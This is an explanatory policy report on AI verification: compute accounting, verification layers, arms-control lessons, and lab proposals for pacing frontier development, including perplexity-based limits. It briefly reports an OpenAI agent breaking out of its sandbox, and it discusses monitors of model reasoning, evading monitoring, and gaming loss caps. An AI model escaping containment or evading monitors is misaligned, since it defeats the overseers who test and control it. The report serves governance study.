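# AI verification research timelines and whether binding limits should wait for them

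## What has to be checked if AI is limited by agreement

AI verification means checking whether a company or state keeps to agreed rules on developing and using artificial intelligence, usually by trying to detect violations. Nuclear arms control has had decades to refine such checks, but research on verifying AI rules dates mostly from 2023 onward. On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called for more of this research in a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow the whole field on purpose. Their one request was that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance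 tools" for pacing automated AI development.

The open letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 five days later, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Senior people were far more likely to sign than other staff. A tally reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) shows that about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, along with about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. SpaceX's AI division was notably absent. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company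 had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they want the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories did not ask for a pause, though some would go further than the text does. Critics such as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the text was far too soft about the danger.

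"Pacing" has no settled meaning. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, use it to mean controlling when AIs above a given capability level appear. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, uses it to mean running AI research below full speed, for example by capping the computing power that companies use for it. An inspector would have to measure model capabilities under the first definition and chip use under the second.

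### The verification gate

The signatories asked for tools without saying when to use them. Many proposals for international limits make these tools a precondition. Under such a verification gate, no binding limit takes effect until the means of checking it meet some standard. A binding limit here is a legally or politically obligatory cap or ban, such as a ban on training runs above a stated size.

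*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, explains why states might insist on verification before accepting limits. A state that restrains itself while a rival does not may fall behind strategically. Its restraint also gives it little protection from some dangers. If a careless developer abroad loses control of a powerful system, the restrained state suffers the damage anyway, and has a weaker AI industry.

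Delaying binding limits until they can be verified also has a downside. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models (the most capable ones of their day) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that rate held, the largest training runs would grow about 25-fold during a two-year wait. Whether the delay is prudent or ruinous therefore depends a good deal on how long it lasts, which depends on what has to be checked.

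### Chips, data centers and the counting of operations

An AI chip is a specialized processor that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The standard unit of comparison is the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Developers link thousands of AI chips into a cluster, inside a data center that supplies power, cooling and fast connections. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Those chips drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes.

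These chips mainly do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, a developer repeatedly runs data through a model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, usually for two to four months. Inference is the use of the trained model, as when a chatbot answers a question. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between inference and R&D, which includes training.

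Most proposals would count computing power, or "compute", because the alternatives are harder to monitor. Algorithms and data fit on a small storage device, and electricity has many other uses, but large AI clusters cost billions of dollars and take up a lot of room. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, adds that a developer can estimate training compute before a model exists, and that outsiders such as cloud companies can help confirm it without seeing trade secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) also places computing power among the most promising routes to verification.

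The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Four quantities give the total for a training run:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. They spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so for language models it usually falls between 20% and 60%. Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% utilization for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

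100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

For comparison, the largest known training run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 figures was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, which this hypothetical cluster would reach in under three days.

An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the length of the run would have to guess the utilization, and across the usual range the formula would give anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶. The inspector would also need to know the number format, because an H100's peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

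A separate calculation, based on the size of the model and the amount of training text, can serve as a cross-check. Training most language models takes about six operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment, of text, with two used to run the text through the model and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, this gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which at 40% utilization would need about 67 days for that much computation, a plausible length for such a run. If a developer's two figures disagreed by more than a factor of ten, Erben and colleagues would treat the gap as evidence of non-compliance. They concede that a developer who falsified the inputs consistently would pass.

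Someone must also decide which operations count. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the AI Act, asks developers to include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples, and to estimate the total to within 30%. It lets them leave out exploratory research and failed experiments. That exemption makes sense if the aim is to identify powerful models, but it would seriously weaken a limit meant to slow research. Epoch AI estimates that experiments, rather than final training runs, used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. This explains the interest in broader accounts, such as the audited disclosures of all compute use that Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

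Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, and it is getting worse because newer models gain much of their ability from longer reasoning during inference and from training on the output of other models. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, but not to track a fixed level of danger over the years.

### Four things to verify

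In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, organizations that own or use large amounts of AI compute would first declare, confidentially, which clusters they have and what they do with them. Both owners and users would need to report because they are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all their chips. Verifiers would then check that the declarations are true, that the declared activities are allowed, and that nothing is missing.

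Suppose several states agree not to train any model above 10²⁶ FLOP unless it first passes a test of whether it helps with biological weapons. A state could break this rule in four ways, and each requires a different check.

1. It could lie about a declared activity, for instance by describing a forbidden training run as weather simulation. Inspectors have to verify that declared uses are what the state says they are.
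2. It could declare the run honestly and hope that nobody notices the model failed the test, or never took it. Inspectors have to verify that the models, data and code have the required properties.
3. It could report a data center but use a third of the chips for a run that appears in no declaration. Inspectors have to account for all the computing done at known sites.
4. It could build a data center in secret, or spread the work over many small clusters. Inspectors have to establish that no hidden capacity of that size exists.

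A regime is roughly as strong as the weakest of these checks, because a cheat will choose the violation least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations of the first three kinds but only 30% of hidden data centers, a determined violator has about a 30% chance of being caught, and improving the other checks would barely change that. Small violations of several kinds can also add up to a large one, which Baker and colleagues would counter by setting the threshold for each check below the limit.

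Outside researchers can already estimate the capacity of large data centers in rival countries. Epoch AI, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), estimates that this site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Such an estimate gives an upper bound on what the chips could do, but it doesn't show what goes on inside the site and helps almost nothing with the first three checks. Monitoring only the famous companies wouldn't be enough either, because the five best-resourced American developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

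Baker and colleagues deliberately limit the scheme to activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. By the formula above, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilization would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, not far above the European threshold. Exempting smaller projects spares universities and ordinary businesses from inspection, but the scheme would miss any danger that a small operation could create.

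### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", or families of methods, that inspectors could use to carry out these checks. Each layer, if fully developed, could cover all four checks by itself. If inspectors combined several, a violator would have to defeat them all.

| Layer | How it would work | New technology needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips log and sign evidence of what they ran | Yes, and insecure chips may need replacing |
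| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices sample the data passing between chips | Yes |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how hard chips worked; trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations through protected channels | No |
| Interviews of personnel | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | No |
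| National intelligence | States use their own spies and intercepts | No |

The three technical layers could be precise, but a capable state could probably get around them until researchers solve open problems in hardware and software. The other three could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Their effectiveness depends largely on how many people a violation requires. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for its first Gemini models, so a state running a secret project on that scale would have to trust many people. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that automation could shrink this number. Nolan reports that by June 2026, Anthropic was attributing the large majority of the code merged into its codebase to its Claude models. The methods that are ready soonest may therefore become less effective just as the automated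 research that worries the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories gets under way.

The six layers are a design on paper. Baker and colleagues drew them from published research and 18 expert interviews, and found a plausible answer to every way of cheating they could think of. That is some reason to think the problem can be solved, but it is no substitute for having skilled attackers try to defeat a working system.

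Confidentiality makes all of this harder. A full declaration would contain model weights (the parameters that make up a finished model), training data and code, which are what a rival would most like to steal. The technical layers therefore depend on secured computers that take in a great deal of information and release very little, ideally just a "pass" or "fail".

### What verification leaves to others

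Detecting a violation is separate from stopping it. In nuclear non-proliferation, the International Atomic Energy Agency conducts inspections and refers apparent cheating to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. The parties to an AI agreement would likewise have to respond to violations themselves, possibly with sanctions, export controls or withdrawal from the deal. Enforcement is easier for a domestic regulator. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, order a model off the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No comparable authority stands above the United States and China. A few proposed devices, notably chips that block forbidden work, would combine detection with enforcement, so whoever controls them could abuse that power.

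Safety testing is also separate from verification. A test, or evaluation, measures what a model can do, such as whether it gives useful help to someone building a weapon. Verification establishes that the tested model is the one the developer trained and put to use, and that no untested model exists elsewhere. Even perfect tests are no use against a model that inspectors don't know about. Inspection, in turn, can't make up for a badly chosen rule. Inspectors might confirm that a training run stayed below its cap on computing operations, and the model could still be dangerous, because better algorithms keep getting more capability from the same number of operations.

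## What it means for verification to be ready

States that delay limits until verification is ready have to define "ready." Verification is ready for a given limit when engineers have built the tools it requires, skilled attackers have tried and failed to defeat them, operators have installed them wherever the limit applies, and the parties accept the results as evidence. Someone who says that a tool "works" may mean any one of these.

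### From prototype to accepted evidence

A prototype shows that a method works when nobody is trying to defeat it. A network tap might accurately record a friendly laboratory's traffic, yet fail against a state that can open the tap, feed it false data or route the real traffic around it. Hostile testing means giving capable attackers the design, a budget and plenty of time to see whether they can fool the device or use it to steal secrets. Factories must then make enough of the devices that pass, and technicians must fit them to all the AI chips already in use.

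Even then, a rival has to believe that the device has no back door and that a "fail" indicates a violation. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, distinguishes monitoring, the gathering of information, from verification, a judgment about compliance that governments make at the political level.

States can accept a verification system that doesn't work well. Before the 1990s, they had agreed to international nuclear inspections, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that these focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the inspections. States can also stop accepting a system. According to SIPRI's 1985 chapter *The politics of verification*, a technical problem stays solved, while détente can turn into confrontation almost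 overnight. For AI, technical solutions may not last either, since new chips and better attacks could defeat a tool that once passed its tests.

The time until one tool is ready is the sum of its successive steps:

tool's date = research and hostile testing + manufacture + installation + agreement

A regime has to wait for the slowest tool it can't do without:

regime's date = latest date among the tools that the limit needs

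In a hypothetical case, a limit needs both a monitoring device and an inspectorate. The device takes four and a half years: two for research and hostile testing, one for manufacture, one for installation and six months for negotiation over its use. The inspectorate takes one year to set up, so the regime is ready when the device is. Recruiting inspectors twice as fast would not bring that date forward, but cutting a year from the device's research would bring it forward by a year. A milder limit that needed only the inspectors could start after one year. If a second device could do the same job and would be ready in three years, the stricter limit could start then.

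Steps can overlap, for instance if factories tool up during testing, which makes the total time shorter than the sum of the steps. A device that fails its hostile tests goes back to research, which adds time. "AI verification" will not all be ready on a single date, because each limit needs different tools and a different standard of performance.

### Adequate verification

The standard for readiness has to be lower than perfection. The International Atomic Energy Agency states in its safeguards glossary that absolute assurance is impossible, and aims for "credible assurances" instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable when it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Verification that meets this standard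 may still miss smaller violations.

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses along the way. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium, and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. "Conversion time" is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. The IAEA's estimates range from 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal to 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes an older rule that inspectors should be able to detect a diversion in roughly the conversion time. Under that rule, they need to check plutonium metal far more often than low-enriched uranium.

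These figures depend on budgets as well as physics. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the international figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that if the IAEA adopted the 4-kilogram figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often on a budget that is already too small, so any change is politically charged.

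For AI, the equivalent of a significant quantity would be the smallest undeclared training run that matters, and the equivalent of conversion time would be how long a cheater needs to finish it. If the parties settle on 10²⁶ FLOP, the run would take about 2.9 million chip-days, since an H100 running at 40% utilization performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. The figures in the last column below are based on the illustrative assumption that better algorithms halve the computation needed for the same model every year.

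| Undeclared H100s | Time to finish the run | Time for an equivalent model two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 days |
| 30,000 | 96 days | 24 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 72 days |

Quarterly inspections might catch a cheater with 10,000 hidden chips in time, but would probably be far too slow for one with 100,000. Inspectors would also have to detect cheating early enough to leave time for a response. The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from decade to decade, but the computing power needed for a training run that matters keeps falling, so a regime that was adequate when it started could become inadequate even if no one broke a rule.

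*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists the choices negotiators would face: how large an undeclared run they must be able to detect, how reliably and how fast, how to add up a run spread across several sites, and when to revise the threshold. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, adds that a regime which detects a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. He therefore wants monitoring during training and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

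### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for five years about what verification would be adequate for a ban on nuclear tests. In 1958, scientists from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. But seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites in person.

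In the nuclear test ban talks, the United States first asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, according to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. It later lowered its request to between eight and ten, and by February 1963 to seven, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. President Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five. Moscow offered three in 1960, none in late 1961, and two or three at the end of 1962. The two sides disagreed partly because of a misunderstanding. Soviet officials believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections in informal conversations without an interpreter, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

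Daley regards both three and seven inspections a year as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and simple arithmetic supports him. If 20 inspections covered a fifth of the unidentified events, there were about 100 such events a year. If the Soviet Union had hidden ten tests among them, and inspectors had chosen sites at random and always recognized a test when they visited one, the chance of catching at least one test would have been 90% with 20 inspections, 53% with seven and 27% with three. For a single hidden test, the chances would have been 20%, 7% and 3%. Real inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious sites. But no seismologist could say whether a 53% risk of exposure was enough to deter Moscow, or how much ten secret tests would have mattered.

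American officials disagreed about how reliable verification had to be. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, would have settled for an imperfect system that discouraged cheating, while conservative Republican senators wanted an ironclad one. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, thought the country ran a greater risk without the treaty than with it. The Soviet leader, Khrushchev, feared spies. According to Burr and Montford, he later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that "we were in a relatively weak position".

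In July 1963 Khrushchev ruled out even one inspection. Within two weeks the negotiators agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Goodby, who worked on the negotiations, recalls in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that monitoring was generally thought adequate for those three environments. Verification was ready for the narrower ban years before it was ready for the full one, as the slowest-component rule would predict.

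Verification was only one reason for the gap. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to continue testing, and that Kennedy won their support by promising an aggressive underground program. More inspections would not have met their objection. The preface to Krass's 1985 book warns that arguments about verification often conceal disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all. The narrower ban also had drawbacks. Underground testing continued for three decades, and the treaty reduced public pressure for a complete ban by ending the most visible explosions.

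### The trade-off between transparency and security

Khrushchev's fear that inspectors would see his country's weakness is an example of a general problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model two states, one of which could arm in secret while the other monitors it. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

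Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that monitors detect it, S is the value of the deal that both sides would lose, G is the cheater's gain from success and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected penalty, which applies if the effort succeeds and becomes obvious or if monitors detect it first. With S = 5, G = 30, k = 1 and a 10% chance of success, monitors need to detect cheating at least 33% of the time. If the chance of success rises to 15% and nothing else changes, they need to detect it about 65% of the time, so a rival has to watch more closely when a state could break out of a deal faster.

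This sets a minimum level of monitoring. There is also a maximum, because inspections may reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the deal. The other state foresees this and refuses the inspections. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always find a workable deal, and monitoring would never have to be perfect.

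Their case studies include Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him, while the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The three settings they examine account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. The cases are convincing evidence that the trade-off obstructs agreements, but they don't establish how often it was the decisive obstacle.

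Daley thinks that AI could make the trade-off worse. Missile silos are easy to see and have one purpose, while a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI clusters are large and visible, like silos, but may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the military at once. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its chips and where its bottlenecks are. Better AI analysis could let a rival learn more from the same data. Even a series of bare compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and the rival could store the reports and analyze them again later with stronger systems.

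He describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a state to release less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, and meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. A technically better monitor can therefore make agreement harder.

Better analysis can make agreement easier, but not always, because it affects both ends of the range. It lets the monitoring state learn more from a given amount of access, which also makes that access more dangerous to grant. Daley does not measure which effect is larger. The Cold War gives some reason for optimism, at least about monitoring from a distance. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the first strategic arms limits of the 1970s possible, since neither side had to let inspectors in.

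### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

The main reply to Daley is that engineers can design a check to reveal compliance and little else. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a good precedent. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized that it couldn't accept them at its own sites. It later devised a sensor for a missile factory's exit that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman report that each side came to see the security risk as mild, even though the system could miss some violations.

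Baker made a similar case for AI in 2023. He argued that if researchers developed secure ways to check chips without exposing private data, the remaining secrecy concerns would be no worse than those that states had already accepted in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, had told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. That condition is demanding. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but points out that nobody has shown a whole regime could keep its secrets from a hostile state. Inspected states would need to check for themselves what a device collected, kept and passed on. No device could limit what a rival works out by combining its output with satellite images and intercepted messages.

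How much such devices would help depends on why agreements fail. Coe and Vaynman believe the trade-off is the main reason domestic opposition is so hard to overcome. If inspections were safe, governments could allow enough of them to satisfy hawks in rival states. Daley draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who gives politics a larger independent role. In the test-ban debate, opponents correctly pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, but they assumed the conditions most favorable to a cheater and treated any remaining doubt as disqualifying. Opponents of that kind would find a new objection even if a device were leak-proof.

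As a remedy, Daley proposes that rivals test the tools together before their positions harden, agree in advance on which threats to test, and state the remaining uncertainty openly. Scientists from many countries did this for nuclear tests, and the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty incorporated their work. It took them two decades, which Daley considers far too slow for AI, so he suggests short, repeated rounds that could begin unofficially. Joint rounds would also let rivals start deciding what they will accept as evidence while the research continues, leaving less to negotiate at the end.

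## Which proposals make limits wait for verification

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tied its own restraint to verification. In *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay that Scientific American dates to June 4, 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that AI already does much of the company's engineering and a growing share of its research. They warn that AI systems may eventually design their own successors, and think the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. They "expect" that Anthropic would stop or slow if there were systems to verify that other developers at or near the frontier had done so.

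Favaro and Clark say a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each lab to be able to verify that the others have stopped. The parties must also settle what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The essay doesn't answer these three questions, or define the limit by training run size or capability level.

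A complete shutdown would be fairly easy to verify, since inspectors could watch the electricity meters. But a pause in development would presumably let companies keep serving customers with their existing models, so inspectors would have to tell that work apart from training and experiments on the same kinds of chips. For a slowdown, the parties would also have to agree on a permitted speed and a way to measure it.

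Favaro and Clark doubt that outsiders could meet even the lower standard of "detectability". They argue that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, that the inputs to training have many other uses, and that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. Daley's comparison of AI clusters to silos is compatible with this argument, because satellite images can reveal a large data center but not which programs it runs.

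The essay gives no date or budget for the verification tools. Anthropic promises research, and conversations with policymakers and other companies "in the coming months". Yet Favaro and Clark point out that earlier regimes, such as the one for intermediate-range missiles, took decades to build, and add, "We don't have that long." The Council on Foreign Relations commentary *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* also treats time as a major obstacle to what it calls an "extremely complex process of AI arms control".

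AI models could become much more capable while limits wait for verification. According to Anthropic, the length of software tasks that models can complete about half the time has been doubling roughly every four months, and reached 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6. If that rate held, the length would double six times during a two-year wait, to about 770 hours, or 19 forty-hour weeks. At the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach about 130 hours, or three weeks.

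### Preparing tools without committing to limits

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes the preparations in much more detail but commits to less. Its August 2026 report, *Preparing for AI research automation*, makes 23 recommendations in response to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, none of which is a limit on AI development.

IFP wants any pacing of AI research to follow an "if-then" rule. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks, and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building applications, making models safer or strengthening society's defenses. AI research might still advance much faster under this rule than it does today.

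The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, would draft the thresholds in advance. But IFP does not ask the government or companies to commit to them, and does not think automation justifies such intervention yet. It sees the planning itself as the main benefit.

IFP is cautious partly because the evidence is mixed. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR, which evaluates AI models, has more than 99% of the tasks automated by 2032. As of August 2026, Anthropic's tests indicated that capabilities were growing faster than before, but Epoch AI's independent tests did not. IFP also worries about losing benefits such as new medicines, and about governments adopting crude measures in a crisis, such as a ban on data centers.

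IFP thinks better verification is needed mainly for targeted international limits. The US government could probably enforce domestic rules today by threatening legal action, although such rules might put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. A reliable international agreement made today would probably require intrusive steps, such as large-scale inspections or data center shutdowns. IFP warns that without better technology, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing".

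Suppose two countries want to stop AI systems from running experiments on their successors but still let them search for new drugs. To check this rule, inspectors must find out what the chips are doing. If they can't, the countries may have to settle for a rule that is easier to check, such as switching off a share of the chips, which would also slow the drug research. Countries can therefore set limits even with poor verification tools, but those limits will block more useful work.

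IFP sets no date for the tools to be ready. A proposed consortium of government, industry and philanthropy would set the date and decide what the tools must be able to verify. IFP's figure for CAISI's funding, at least $84 million a year, would cover all of the center's work, not only verification. IFP does not insist that every agreement wait for the tools. If rapid progress led governments or companies to seek a deal before the tools existed, IFP expects that intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking.

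### A limit on capability, measured by perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) may become relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards.

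Altman and Brockman's plan would require evidence of safety before a lab exceeds a limit. A verification gate would instead delay the limit itself until compliance can be checked. Their plan could therefore, in principle, start with a limit that each lab adopts on trust. But Constantin notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

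They do argue that shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind. In September, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. Altman and Brockman say this came "at a real competitive cost". The episode shows that a company can stop for a while without verifying what its rivals are doing, but it might not want to stop for long because it could fall behind them.

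Their preferred measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which they call the "closest approximation of model IQ". Jakub Pachocki had suggested it on November 22. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is its average "surprise" at the tokens that actually do:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the correct second token, and so on. Better predictions mean a lower loss. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as loss, which he calls log-perplexity, falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. If he uses natural logarithms, as in the formula, a loss of 0.70 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as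 if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One example would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehavior in a model's written reasoning.

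Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think this would be good, but not as good as other pacing proposals. A numerical limit is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, but they still expect developers to find ways around it.

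### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's record of loss and offered to work on shared measures, but identified three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

The first is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward the model for doing tasks well. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 models have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but scores 137 to o3's 149. A cap on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

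Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues point out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the model gives each of these a probability of e⁻³⁰⁰. This adds 300/1,000, or 0.3, to the average loss. A model with a true loss of 0.65 would then score 0.95 and appear to be well within a limit that forbids losses below 0.70. Inspectors who saw the loss on each token would notice this trick, but subtler changes to the training method could be hard to tell from ordinary design choices.

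Kaplan's third concern is that limiting only pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. He would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

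### What an outsider would need to see

A perplexity limit would need a common test before anyone could enforce it. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 700. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56, and the second appears to have broken a limit that the first has only just reached. Dividing total surprise by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, provided both models read the same text.

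Inspectors would also need access to the model as it was before reinforcement learning, including the probabilities it assigns to each token, not just the answers an ordinary customer sees. Because developers would want a *high* loss under such a cap, inspectors would also need training records to check for deliberate handicaps. They would still have to search for undeclared training, as they would under a compute limit, and they would need access to some of a company's most closely guarded secrets. Foreign intelligence agencies can estimate a data center's capacity from outside, but they have no comparable way to measure loss.

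Compute is easier to observe but a poorer guide to capability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often far less. A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed these models, including some that advanced the frontier.

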